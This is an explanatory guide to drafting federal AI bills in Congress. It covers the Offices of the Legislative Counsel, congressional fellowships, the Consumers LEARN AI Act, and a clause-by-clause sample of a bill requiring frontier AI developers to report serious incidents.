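# Drafting AI bills with the House and Senate Offices of the Legislative Counsel

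## Who writes the text of a federal AI bill?

Only members of Congress can introduce a federal bill, but they rarely write the text themselves. Most of it comes from lawyers in two nonpartisan bodies, the Office of the Legislative Counsel of the House of Representatives (the House office) and the Office of the Legislative Counsel of the Senate (the Senate office). These lawyers work from a drafting request, a message in which a congressional office asks for text and states the policy it wants. For an AI bill, the person making the request may be a fellow, a specialist who joins a congressional office for a fixed period and is usually paid by an outside programme.

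AI bills vary a lot in size. The GUARD Act would make chatbots verify their users' ages. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the draft Great American AI Act, a framework for frontier models. It runs to nearly 270 pages, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*.

### From bill to statute

A representative introduces a bill by putting it in the "hopper", a box on the House floor, or by emailing it to the Clerk. The Speaker, who presides over the House, refers it to one or more committees according to its subject, nearly always on the Parliamentarian's advice. The committee may hold hearings. To advance the bill, it holds a markup, a meeting at which members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full House. The House then debates and votes on the bill, the Senate has to pass identical text, and the President has to sign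 it, unless Congress overrides a veto. A bill dies if it hasn't completed these steps by the end of the two-year Congress. Resolutions look much like bills, but as the Congressional Research Service's *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution* (2023) explains, only joint resolutions can make or change law; the other kinds deal with Congress's internal business.

An amendment changes either a bill before Congress or a law already in force. A bill that is enacted becomes a statute, also called a public law. The US Code arranges the general and permanent statutes by subject under numbered titles. Congress has enacted some of these titles as law. For the others, the binding text is the original statute as amended by later statutes. Drafters need current copies of those statutes, which the House office maintains as compilations. The office had 2,452 of them online in March 2024, according to *Statement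 of E. Wade Ballou, Jr., Legislative Counsel* (Ballou 2024), testimony to House appropriators by the office's head at the time.

Members attach many proposals to a larger bill that Congress expects to pass, especially the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence bill. *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, the April 2025 testimony of Ballou's successor, reports that members filed more than 1,387 amendments during House work on the 2025 NDAA and that the House agreed to 338 of them.

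### The two drafting offices

Professional drafting in Congress began as an academic experiment. In 1916 the Legislative Drafting Research Fund at Columbia University offered the House the help of Middleton Beaman, a law professor, who spent the next two years drafting with the Committee on Ways and Means, according to the House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *About* page. The House considered the experiment a success, and the Revenue Act of 1918, which became law in February 1919, set up a Legislative Drafting Service with one branch for each chamber. Congress renamed it in 1924, partly because people confused it with the Legislative Reference Service, and gave the House branch its own charter in 1970, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Legislative Counsel: House* (2014). The House lawyers at first worked mostly on tax. Budget Counsel, a reference site on the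 federal budget, notes that their work gradually spread to every area of federal law.

The House office's charter, in Title 2 of the U.S. Code, makes it responsible for helping the House achieve a "clear, faithful, and coherent expression of legislative policies". The Speaker appoints the head of the office, called the Legislative Counsel, without regard to party and can remove that person at will. On request, the office drafts for committees and individual members, advises members who are managing a floor debate, and helps the House's negotiators when the two chambers have passed different versions of a bill. It also advises on drafts written by others, which matters when an outside group supplies the first text.

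The Senate office still operates under the 1919 law. The U.S. Code's *Title 2, Chapter 9* requires it to help draft public bills, resolutions and amendments at the request of any Senate committee. It began helping individual senators later, as federal law grew, according to its *About Us* page. The President pro tempore appoints the head of the office, and William Baird has held the post since 2018.

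Both offices stay neutral on policy. The House office's charter forbids it to argue for or against any legislation, except that the Speaker or a committee may ask it to comment on a proposal that directly affects the office's functions. The Senate office's *Policies Governing the Performance of Duties* say attorneys take no part in forming policy, though they discuss it with the client until they understand it well enough to draft. So an attorney can ask which companies a duty on "AI developers" should reach, or point out that a penalty may raise a constitutional problem, but should not take a position on whether Congress should regulate those developers.

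The offices would find it hard to stay neutral without confidentiality. An attorney-client relationship covers what a member or committee tells the lawyers, so two members with opposite views on AI can use the same office without either learning what the other requested. Confidentiality also keeps outsiders from seeing who requested a provision.

The public cannot use either office, because the offices' charters make Congress the client. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel refers people with ideas for legislation to their own representative, and the Senate office has long accepted requests only from senators and their staff. An AI company, a think tank or a university researcher who wants these lawyers to draft legislation must first persuade a member or a committee to ask.

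Members of Congress do not have to use the Offices of the Legislative Counsel. No general House rule requires a bill to go through the House office, although the Congressional Research Service calls its use by members and staff "nearly universal". Senate rules don't require it either. The closest thing to a requirement is in the guidelines of the House Rules Committee, which sets the terms of floor debate for major bills. They tell members to seek the House office's help with floor amendments they want the committee to allow, partly to make sure each amendment fits the latest version of the bill. The NDAA, for example, changes by hundreds of pages on its way through the House, so an amendment written for last month's version may cite the wrong lines.

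### How much the offices produce

In the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024), the House office prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments. Members introduced 10,564 bills in the House over the same period, so at least 65 per cent of the bills the attorneys prepared were never introduced. Some of that work was surely useful anyway, since a member can learn from a draft that an idea will not work, but it takes up the same attorneys' time. The office had 61 attorneys in the first year and 68 in the second, which works out to an average of about 800 documents per attorney over the two years, ranging from one-line amendments to very long bills.

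The House has responded by hiring. The figures below come from Burke's testimony.

| Date | Attorneys | Average years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 47 | 15.5 |
| 2020 | 53 | 12.8 |
| 2022 | 59 | 12.3 |
| 2024 | 68 | 11.4 |
| April 2025 | 73 | 12.1 |

Experience rose slightly at the end because four of the 11 attorneys who joined that fiscal year had worked in the office before. Other new attorneys take a long time to become useful. Ballou describes a two-year apprenticeship in which two senior attorneys typically train each newcomer, and the House needs those same senior attorneys for its hardest bills. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* reports, from Burke's testimony in March 2026, that the office had 78 attorneys and 23 support staff, and that 58 per cent of the attorneys had served less than ten years. Requests have also been growing,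 and some arrive with text from a chatbot attached.

Comparable current figures for the Senate office do not seem to be public. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Legislative Counsel: Senate* (2014) reported that it had about 30 attorneys, when the House office had about 50. Budgets give a rough idea of the current difference in size. For fiscal year 2026, Congress provided $9.4 million for the Senate office and $18.7 million for the House office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026).

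### Who decides what

The member decides what the policy is and whether to introduce the bill. By signing the bill as its sponsor, the member takes responsibility for its contents.

Congressional staff turn a member's wish into a proposal that an attorney can draft. Personal office staff, who work for one member, may get very little direction from that member. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that people on Capitol Hill come to him saying "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no further direction. The staff must then propose what problem the bill addresses, whom it covers and what it might cost. They also consider tactics, because a bill's wording affects which committee receives it, and sponsors usually want a friendly committee or one they sit on.

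Committee staff organise hearings and markups for a committee that handles bills on a subject, and negotiate changes for its leaders. Their view of a bill can therefore matter more to its prospects than its author's does. The House office often assigns attorneys to particular committees, so committee staff and their drafters may know each other and the underlying statutes well. A personal office starts its first AI bill without that advantage.

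Fellows work in either kind of office and have no separate authority. Some still have a good deal of influence, because they may be the only people in the room who know how a model is trained or evaluated. Nickelson writes in *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow* that how much freedom a fellow gets depends on the member, the chief of staff and the legislative director.

Anna Nickelson, a roboticist, spent a year from January 2025 as a fellow with Senator Ben Ray Luján, on the team that covered his work on the Senate Commerce Committee. According to her 2026 account, committee activity took up most of her time. The committee held a hearing or markup almost every week, and the team spent two to five days on a briefing memo for each one the senator planned to attend. This work included background research, meetings with interest groups, and writing questions that would fit into the senator's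 five minutes. She also helped draft and introduce legislation with offices of both parties and made substantial contributions to the TEST AI Act, but much of the longer-term work had to wait for recess, when Congress is not in session. Her committee was unusually busy, and was on its twelfth markup halfway through the year, when another fellow was still looking forward to a first.

### The fellowship programmes

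Congress takes fellows partly because it has cut its own expertise. Noveck (2025), in written testimony for a House hearing, estimated that committee staff were roughly 40 per cent below their 1980 level, and that in-house expertise at Congress's research, audit and budget agencies was 45 per cent below its mid-1970s level. Congress also abolished its Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s, after the office had produced some 750 reports in 23 years. Since 2019, a science and technology team at the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency, has taken over part of that work, and it now has more than 100 staff.

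TechCongress recruits early- and mid-career technologists and places them with members and committees of Congress. By December 2025 it had placed 130 fellows, and 35 of them had taken full-time staff jobs in Congress, according to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers*. Of the five who did so in 2025, one took on AI and export controls for Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, and another took on emerging technologies for Representative Jan Schakowsky, a Democrat.

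The Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows working on AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Its call for the 2027 cohort appears in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*. Applicants answer written questions, give interviews and references, and do a short paid work test. Accepted fellows train part-time and remotely from January to March, then approach host offices in April and May. Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews, and nearly all find a host. Fellows in Congress earn a base salary of $130,000, or at least $190,000 at the new senior level, plus a $17,000 stipend in place of benefits. Junior fellows earn $78,000 and can go only to think tanks. The term is 12 months and may be renewable once. Horizon counts more than 100 fellows and alumni,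 and over 90 per cent of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs.

### The dispute over who pays

Host offices don't pay for the experts they receive, and critics ask what the funders get in return. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* makes the most detailed complaint about Horizon. It traces Horizon's first $2.9 million to Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism. Many members of that movement fear catastrophe from advanced AI and favour controls on chip exports to China. Horizon received another $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, which belongs to the same donors, Meta co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife.

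The article's main example is the GAIN AI Act. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced it in August 2025, and senators then added it to their version of the NDAA. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. While the fellow was there, Banks's office also worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia and China.

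The article documents the fellow's funding and placement, and a bill that many of the funders' allies would like, but it does not show that the fellow wrote or shaped any of the bill. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked, and the Senate Office of the Legislative Counsel could not say because of confidentiality. Senators also had their own reasons to worry about chips going to China.

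Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objects more broadly to fellows working on policies in which their funders have an interest. He describes the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". His conflict-of-interest objection holds even if no one can trace a particular clause to a fellow. The word "industry" fits the GAIN AI Act less well, because the bill would restrict chipmakers' sales while helping American companies that want to buy chips. The evidence in this case bears mainly on concerns about a philanthropic movement rather than corporate lobbying.

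Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology, and leaves the direction of fellows' work entirely to their hosts. At the time of the article, it had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Some fellows have published essays against the movement's more apocalyptic arguments about AI. This is decent evidence against a party line but weaker evidence against subtler influence, since a programme that chooses which experts to train also affects which problems a busy office hears about first. The drafting attorneys do not guard against this influence, because their duty of neutrality obliges them to draft a fellow's idea as faithfully as anyone else's, provided the member wants it.

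Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, thinks privately funded fellowships are broadly good, especially when they persuade technical people to stay in government. He asks why Congress relies on them when it could hire the experts itself. A more modest step would be for the House to keep better track of its fellows. The American Governance Institute's *FY2027 legislative branch appropriations proposals* (2026) include a study on how to do this.

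## How does an AI policy idea become a draft ready to introduce?

Most AI bills start as a problem that someone in a congressional office wants to fix. Staff check whether the fix needs a new law, get the member's approval, send a drafting request, answer the drafting attorney's questions and revise the drafts. They also collect comments and cosponsors before the member introduces the bill. These steps often happen out of order. In the Library of Congress' *A Congress.gov Interview with Wade Ballou*, Ballou says negotiators from the two chambers sometimes agree on a bill before anyone has introduced it. He still thinks people should learn the ideal path, because it shows them where in the process a question belongs.

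### Deciding whether to ask for a bill

According to the House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026), staff should start with the problem and the goal, then work out the specific means of reaching it. Doing so may show that a bill is the wrong tool. The policy may be too hard to state precisely, impossible to enforce, or unconstitutional. Existing law may already achieve the goal, or an agency might agree to enforce that law differently. A member who only wants Congress to express a view can use a nonbinding resolution.

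Checking existing law matters a lot for AI, because many statutes apply whatever technology a company uses. Booth's *AI Governance and Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor* discusses consumer protection laws that already apply to AI in financial services and gaps that need legislation. An office worried about AI in lending would want to know whether existing law already covers the problem. The Congressional Research Service can help. In Maryland Sea Grant's *From the Lab Bench to Capitol Hill*, a fellow describes asking it what Congress has tried before, what the evidence shows, what a proposal would cost and where interest groups disagree.

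Crystal Grant, a former TechCongress fellow, recalls in *Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow* that a letter from members was sometimes enough to end an improper practice. Grant's research into the statistical methods of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also led the agency to correct a miscalculated COVID mortality risk for people of colour. This is one fellow's account, but it fits the House office's advice to consider alternatives to legislation first. Members can also hold hearings, ask the Government Accountability Office for a report, or fund an agency to do the work.

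If a bill still looks necessary, the member should approve the policy before anyone asks for text. Neither office seems to have a public rule about this, but drafting a policy the member doesn't want takes an attorney's time away from other members' requests.

### Sending the drafting request

The Senate Office of the Legislative Counsel used to publish advice on what a request should contain. According to a January 2017 copy of its *Requesting Assistance*, a request should state the problem and the policy in a way that is "as clear and complete as possible" and give the name and telephone number of the staff member primarily responsible for answering questions. If the requesting office needs the draft by a certain time, it should state a reasonable deadline. Staff should call or email before visiting, so that an attorney who knows the subject is free to talk.

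Outsiders can't check whether this 2017 advice is still current, because the detailed guidance on the Senate Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Our Services* page is now open only to Senate employees. A new fellow should read it there. The 2017 advice still fits the process now described on the office's *Legislative Drafting* page. The office assigns each request to an attorney who specialises in the relevant area of law. The attorney works out precise language, considers how it would fit into existing law, looks for constitutional and other legal problems, and helps the requesting office revise the text to deal with them.

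The 2017 guidance calls for one responsible person but does not specify who else should join the call. For an AI bill, it makes sense to include both the aide who can speak for the member and whoever understands the technology. A fellow can explain why a threshold based on computing power would miss some dangerous models, but may have no authority to choose a different threshold.

The House office considers findings and statements of purpose generally unnecessary, and it asks members who want either in their bill to supply a first draft.

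### The attorney's questions

The House office publishes the questions that staff should be able to answer once they have decided to legislate. The table shows what a member who wants AI companies to report serious accidents to the federal government would still have to decide.

| House office's question | What the member's staff must decide |
|---|---|
| Scope: to whom or what does the policy apply? | Whether the duty covers companies that train models, companies that build products on them, or both. Whether it covers universities and small firms. Which accidents count as serious. |
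| Administration: who carries it out? | Which agency receives the reports, whether it needs a new office for them, and whether the states have any role. |
| Enforcement: what if someone doesn't comply? | Whether a company that hides an accident faces a civil or a criminal penalty, or whether companies that report promptly get some benefit. |
| Timing: when does it start? | How long the agency has to set up a reporting system, how long companies have to prepare, and whether smaller companies start later. |
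| Existing law: what does it conflict with? | What happens when a company must already report the same event as a cyberattack, and whether to amend that law or add a separate duty. |

The House office asks whether a policy for "the States" also covers the territories and the District of Columbia, and whether a policy for individuals also covers corporations. Members also need to specify what kind of incentive they want. A member who wants to "help small firms test their models" could mean a grant, a tax credit, a tax deduction or a tax exclusion, and each leads to a different bill.

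For each of these questions, staff need to know what the member wants, but they don't need a lawyer's answer. If the member hasn't decided, staff should tell the attorney. An attorney who has to guess will produce a draft that looks finished but contains a choice the member didn't make.

### The queue

New bills for individual members wait behind almost everything else. The Senate Committee on Rules and Administration set the Senate office's order of priority, which appears in a January 2017 copy of the Senate Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Office Policies*:

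1. Measures in conference, where negotiators from the two chambers settle their differences
2. Amendments to measures on the Senate floor
3. Amendments to measures before committees
4. New measures for senators to introduce

Within each group, the office gives preference to the requests it received first. The House office works similarly. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2014 that the House office gave priority to legislation facing imminent conference, markup or floor action. Under the U.S. Code (2022), the head of that office may also, with the Speaker's approval, limit how much of its resources any one member uses.

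How long a new bill waits therefore depends partly on what else its attorneys are handling. Burke says the health finance team, for example, can build up a backlog of new bills while it prepares for a committee markup. In April 2025, he hoped to fill the office's most urgent vacancies and then create a "floater team" of two or three attorneys who would move each week to wherever they were needed most. An AI proposal can move up the Senate office's list if a senator offers it as an amendment to a bill already in committee or on the floor, which is another reason so many proposals end up in the NDAA.

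The House office can be especially busy in the opening weeks of a Congress. In the first 60 days of the current one, which began in January 2025, it received 5,623 requests, 72 per cent more than in the same period two years earlier. Over the first 13 months, the total was only 5.7 per cent higher, at 23,239 against 21,979, according to figures from Burke's later testimony in The Next Web. If both counts use the same definition, the House office received about 1,100 fewer requests between day 60 and the end of month 13 than in the same part of the previous Congress. A congressional office with no urgent reason to introduce its bill in January might do better to wait until spring, although the early rush probably leaves a backlog.

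The best time to send a request is hard to judge. Under its 2017 rules, the Senate office handles requests within each group in the order it receives them, which favors sending them early. But in guidance from the same time, the office also asks for a complete policy, which takes time to prepare. Burke gives another reason to contact the House office early. He says its attorneys teach staff mainly through drafting, especially in collaborative sessions, but heavy workloads leave too little time for those sessions. A reasonable compromise is to send the request once the member has approved the main policy, with a list of the choices that remain open.

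Waiting until just before a vote is a bad idea. In his 2019 testimony, Ballou warned that deadlines for the Rules Committee and the House floor increasingly left attorneys unable to review proposed language properly or judge whether it would work in law, and that at best they could format it.

### Formatting without legal review

Burke told appropriators in April 2025 that the House office had recently set up its first "formatting only" track. A client who already has text can ask the office to put it into the proper form without legal review.

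The client gets the bill back sooner, and the attorneys can spend their time on requests that need legal judgment. Correct formatting also makes text written by outsiders easier for the Clerk and the Government Publishing Office to process. But the client gives up the review described above, in which an attorney checks whether the text does what the member wants, conflicts with existing law or raises a constitutional problem. A correctly formatted accident-reporting bill could still leave out the penalty or give the job to an agency that can't do it.

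Burke defends the track by arguing that legislative proposals serve "a variety of legitimate goals" and that not every client wants full review. A member may introduce a bill to start a debate, without expecting it to pass. The track also seems reasonable for a bill that an attorney reviewed in the last Congress, if the laws it touches have not changed.

Having the attorneys only format a draft is riskier for an AI bill that another member might later attach to the NDAA. Text that its sponsor meant as symbolic could then become law, and by then the attorneys would be working under the deadlines Ballou described. Staff who chose formatting to save time should ask for a full review as soon as the bill has a real chance of advancing.

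### Comments, revisions and companion bills

The first full draft of a bill is usually revised. A fellow in Senator Luján's office, writing in IEEE-USA InSight, describes "many rounds of drafting with the Senate's lawyers" on a wildfire bill. The fellow also gathered comments from federal agencies, universities, national laboratories, nonprofits, companies and other Senate offices, and eight other senators backed the bill when Luján introduced it. Genasci Smith, who spent a summer working on AI and cybersecurity for Senator John Hickenlooper, writes in *Technology, National Security, and Public Policy* that bills rarely end up as people first drafted or imagined them. Both accounts are personal, but they agree with each other and with how the drafting offices describe their work.

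Staff benefit from consulting people who know the law as well as people who know AI. While working on the renewal of a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, Genasci Smith spoke to a Stanford professor who had helped draft the original. Grant met academics and civil society leaders to understand the changes they had suggested to a bill. Staff can then tell the attorney whether the member accepts each suggestion, so the attorney doesn't have to guess from forwarded comments.

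The attorneys must keep drafts confidential, but the client can share them. Staff who worry about leaks can describe the policy to outsiders without sharing the text. Confidentiality also affects cosponsors, so when two members are working on a bill together, their staff should tell the attorney who may see drafts and send instructions. Otherwise, the attorney may have to deal with one office at a time.

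A companion bill is a version of the same bill in the other chamber. It needs extra coordination because neither drafting office can assume it may discuss a client's request with the other. When members want to introduce both versions on the same day, their staff should exchange drafts themselves and give both sets of attorneys permission to talk. If the first bill is already public, the second office can cite its number. Ballou says that when a request builds on a public bill, the drafters start from the version on Congress.gov.

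Staff should also decide whether the House and Senate bills need to match. Identical text makes it easier for the chambers to pass the same bill, but the Luján fellow worked on a Senate bill that was only "related" to a House one. A House sponsor must also submit a statement of the bill's constitutional authority, which the Congressional Research Service covers in its guidance on introducing House bills.

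### The Consumers LEARN AI Act

Kiri Wagstaff's year in the Senate shows how these steps fit together. She worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory from 2003 to 2022, where she used machine learning for space exploration and helped operate a Mars rover. In August 2023 she interviewed for a fellowship with Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, got an offer three days later, and flew to Washington that month. She was one of six AI specialists whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science recruited as a "rapid response" group.

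In *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress*, Wagstaff (2025) recalls listing ideas for AI legislation, which Kelly then commented on and ranked. One idea was to teach consumers what AI can and can't do. Her slides illustrate the need with lawyers who trusted a chatbot and cited court cases that did not exist. She also looked at what the government was already doing. Its financial literacy commission, running since 2003, gave her a model, but the government's consumer advice site had nothing about AI.

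Wagstaff had written research papers and proposals, but never a law, and she wondered whether there was a flowchart for turning an idea into a bill. The rest of the office helped her, and she thanks its legislative director, general counsel, legislative assistant and legislative aide by name. She doesn't describe the exchanges with the Senate's attorneys in her slides, but the first page of the bill has the Senate office's initials, "S.L.C.", at the top.

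The bill required the Secretary of Commerce to develop a national strategy for AI literacy and run a public campaign in several languages. It also called for guidance on particular uses of AI, such as personal finance and healthcare. It was easier to draft than many AI bills because the duties fell on a government department, so nobody had to define which companies the law covered or how to punish them. A fellow working on rules for AI developers can expect many more questions.

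Finding a Republican to lead the bill with Kelly took more persuasion. Wagstaff hoped for someone on the Senate Commerce Committee, which would handle the bill. One office objected that Kelly wasn't on that committee, another was busy with a different AI topic, and a third asked whether the bill could cost nothing. Someone else didn't want to lead but might cosponsor. Mike Rounds of South Dakota eventually agreed, and the two senators introduced the bill on 30 July 2024, 11 months after Wagstaff arrived. Starting the search earlier might have saved time, but a possible partner needs something definite to consider. The public guidance from the Offices of the Legislative Counsel doesn't cover when to start looking.

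The team had also built support outside Congress. *Kelly, Rounds Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Enhance Consumer Literacy and Confidence*, published by Senator Mark Kelly's office, includes endorsements from AARP (which represents older Americans), IBM and a software trade association. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Literacy Work*, Wagstaff credits "productive conversations with the House" for the companion bill, which followed on 19 September.

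In *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, Wagstaff (2026) is struck by how much Congress differs from its public image. She describes daily research and negotiation by people who want to get things right, while the media show scandals and personalities. She also concludes that individuals can have a large influence. Her own experience supports this for the text of a bill, but not for getting Congress to act on it.

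The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee and took no further action before the Congress ended (LegiList, *Consumers LEARN AI Act*). A similar proposal from Senators Todd Young and Brian Schatz for a one-year campaign got further. The committee sent it to the full Senate in December 2024 (U.S. Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act*, 2024), but it expired when the Congress ended weeks later.

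In May 2025 all four senators introduced a combined bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 1699* (2025). It kept the name of the Young and Schatz bill and extended the campaign to five years. It also kept Wagstaff's guidance on particular uses of AI, but it dropped the national strategy and provided no money. In June 2026 the bill was still in the Commerce Committee, with no action since its referral 13 months earlier, according to LegiList's *Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act*.

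## How is an AI policy put into statutory language, and where do drafts go wrong?

The Consumers LEARN AI Act imposed duties only on a government department. A bill that regulates AI companies needs more exact wording, because a company facing a penalty will look for a reading under which it owes nothing. Hirsch's 1989 manual *Drafting Federal Law*, published by the House office, treats writing the text as the drafter's last task, and the quickest if the policy is already settled in detail.

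Suppose a member has approved a policy that "developers of the most powerful AI models must report serious incidents to a federal agency". The sample clauses below are invented, but real proposals are similar. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill of 25 June on reporting models' dangerous capabilities. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require incident reports and audits, among other things. Representative Obernolte introduced it on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its text contains examples of many common drafting problems.

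### An incident-reporting bill, clause by clause

The House Office of the Legislative Counsel usually puts the main rule first, so that readers learn what the law does before they reach the details. Exceptions and special rules follow, and definitions come near the end.

> (a) REPORT REQUIRED.—A covered developer shall submit to the Secretary a report on each serious incident not later than 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that the incident has occurred.

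"Shall" makes the report compulsory, while "may" would leave it to the developer. The clause is in the singular because "developers shall report serious incidents" lets a company argue that it need not report a single incident. Under Title 1 of the US Code, courts read plurals as including the singular, but the House office prefers text that is clear without that rule. The reporting deadline runs from when the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred. If it ran from the incident itself, a company could break the law before discovering that someone had stolen its model.

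> (b) EXCEPTION.—Subsection (a) does not apply to an incident that a covered developer deliberately causes in a controlled test, if the incident causes no harm outside the test.

Developers try to make their models misbehave during safety testing. Without this exception, they would have to report the tests in which they succeed, which might lead them to test less.

> (c) IMMEDIATE DANGER.—If a serious incident presents an immediate risk of death, the covered developer shall also notify the Secretary by telephone not later than 24 hours after discovering the risk.

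The FRONTIER Act requires developers to report incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours "except as provided in paragraph (2)". That paragraph tells them to notify law enforcement within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unless it says they must "also" notify law enforcement, a company could argue that this notice replaces the report to the Commerce Department, and that it never has to tell the department about the most dangerous incidents, which is surely the opposite of what the sponsors want.

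> (d) PUBLICATION.—The Secretary may publish a summary of a report, but may not disclose a trade secret.
>
> (e) CIVIL PENALTY.—A covered developer that violates subsection (a) or (c) is liable to the United States for a civil penalty of not more than $1,000,000 for each violation.

"May not" is a firm prohibition. The House office prefers it to "shall not", which courts usually read the same way but is open to some obscure arguments. The FRONTIER Act uses both in its transparency section, so someone could ask whether they mean different things.

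A penalty clause should also specify how to count violations. Under the FRONTIER Act, each day counts as a separate violation, so a report 30 days late could cost a developer up to $30 million. The sample clause has no daily rule, so the developer could argue that the same delay costs at most $1 million.

> (f) DEFINITIONS.—In this section:
>
> (1) COVERED DEVELOPER.—The term "covered developer" means a person that trains a covered model.
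>
> (2) COVERED MODEL.—The term "covered model" means an artificial intelligence model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
>
> (3) SECRETARY.—The term "Secretary" means the Secretary of Commerce.
>
> (4) SERIOUS INCIDENT.—The term "serious incident" means the theft of a covered model's weights, or a death or serious injury that a covered model causes.

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model. "Means" limits the definition to the incidents listed, while "includes" would leave a developer unsure whether, say, a long service failure also counted. "Includes, but is not limited to" adds nothing to "includes", and can make a plain "includes" elsewhere in the bill look as if it introduces a closed list.

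The FRONTIER Act muddles "includes" and "does not include" in its definition of "property". Read straight through, the second half becomes "the term 'property' includes does not include the loss of value of equity". The clause is evidently meant to keep a fall in a company's share price from counting as property damage. The U.S. House of Representatives' earlier *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the June discussion draft from Obernolte and Trahan, avoids this problem in its definition of "deploy" by putting "means" and "does not include" in separate subparagraphs.

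> (g) EFFECTIVE DATE.—This section applies to an incident that occurs on or after the date that is 180 days after the date of enactment of this Act.
>
> (h) AUTHORIZATION OF APPROPRIATIONS.—There is authorized to be appropriated to the Secretary to carry out this section $5,000,000 for each of fiscal years 2028 through 2030.

A bill takes effect on enactment unless it provides otherwise, so clause (g) gives the Commerce Department time to build a reporting system. The FRONTIER Act gives the department 180 days to build one but does not clearly postpone developers' duty to use it.

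A law that tells an agency to act already authorises unlimited spending on that task, so clause (h) sets a ceiling, which many newcomers don't expect. "Such sums as may be necessary", with no years attached, is therefore pointless. The clause doesn't provide any money. Congress does that in a separate appropriations bill, where House rules let members object to spending that no existing law authorises.

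The illustration has no findings or statement of purpose. The House office warns that if a purpose clause differs from the operative text, people may interpret the difference in ways that are hard to predict. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, shows how this could happen. Its stated purposes are mainly to collect evidence to help Congress oversee AI, but its operative text bars developers from releasing an advanced system unless they join a federal testing programme, and fines violators at least $1 million a day. A company challenging the ban would probably quote the stated purposes.

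Findings can help show that Congress has the constitutional power to regulate something, for example because it affects interstate commerce. The FRONTIER Act seems to address that power in its definitions instead. It covers models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". The June draft's definition didn't include that phrase.

### Adding the policy to an existing law

The sample bill is freestanding. Its sponsor could instead amend the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates federal AI research. The change would look like this:

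> Title LIII of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (15 U.S.C. 9441 et seq.) is amended by adding at the end the following:
>
> "SEC. 5304. REPORTING OF SERIOUS INCIDENTS.
>
> "(a) REPORT REQUIRED.—A covered developer shall submit…"

Drafters call the instruction at the top "outside the quotes" and the new section "inside the quotes". Once the bill becomes law, the words inside the quotes belong to the 2020 Act, so its general definitions apply to them and "this Act" no longer refers to the new bill. If the drafter copied clause (g) into the new section unchanged, "the date of enactment of this Act" would mean 1 January 2021, and the reporting duty would cover incidents from mid-2021 onward. The House office puts an amendment's effective date outside the quotes and applies it to "the amendments made by this section".

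Section numbers cause the same trouble. The Great American AI Act draft would add a section to the 2020 Act directing a new federal AI centre to analyse audit reports "submitted under section 112". The drafters meant section 112 of their own bill, but the phrase is part of the text being added to the 2020 Act, so it refers to section 112 of that Act.

Drafters cite a title of the US Code directly if Congress has enacted that title as law, as in "section 553 of title 5, United States Code". Otherwise they cite the original statute. Congress has not enacted title 15 itself as law, and that title contains the federal definition of AI. A bill should therefore cite section 5002 of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and can add "15 U.S.C. 9401" in brackets to help readers find it. The Code's wording can also differ from the statute's. The original definitions begin "In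 this division", as AGORA's *National AI Initiative Act* shows, because the Act is one division of a much larger defence law. The Code's editors changed this to "In this chapter", so a drafter who copies from the Code may copy words that Congress never enacted.

Experienced drafters also make citation mistakes. The editors of the U.S. Code note that the 2020 Act cites "50 U.S.C. 3003" where it probably should have cited the National Security Act of 1947. Congress hasn't enacted title 50 as law, nor has it enacted title 42, which the FRONTIER Act cites for its definition of willful misconduct. Readers can still find the right provision in both cases.

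Renumbering is riskier, and Hirsch advises against it when it isn't necessary. The Great American AI Act draft would insert two definitions into section 5002 but move the later ones down by five places, leaving three numbers unused. "Machine learning" would move from paragraph (11) to paragraph (16), and "Initiative Office" would become paragraph (11). Any law or contract that cites paragraph (11) for machine learning would point to the wrong definition.

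A freestanding bill is probably the better choice for incident reporting. The 2020 Act deals mostly with research and coordination, so it has few enforcement provisions to build on, and a freestanding bill can still use the Act's definition of AI.

### What counts as artificial intelligence?

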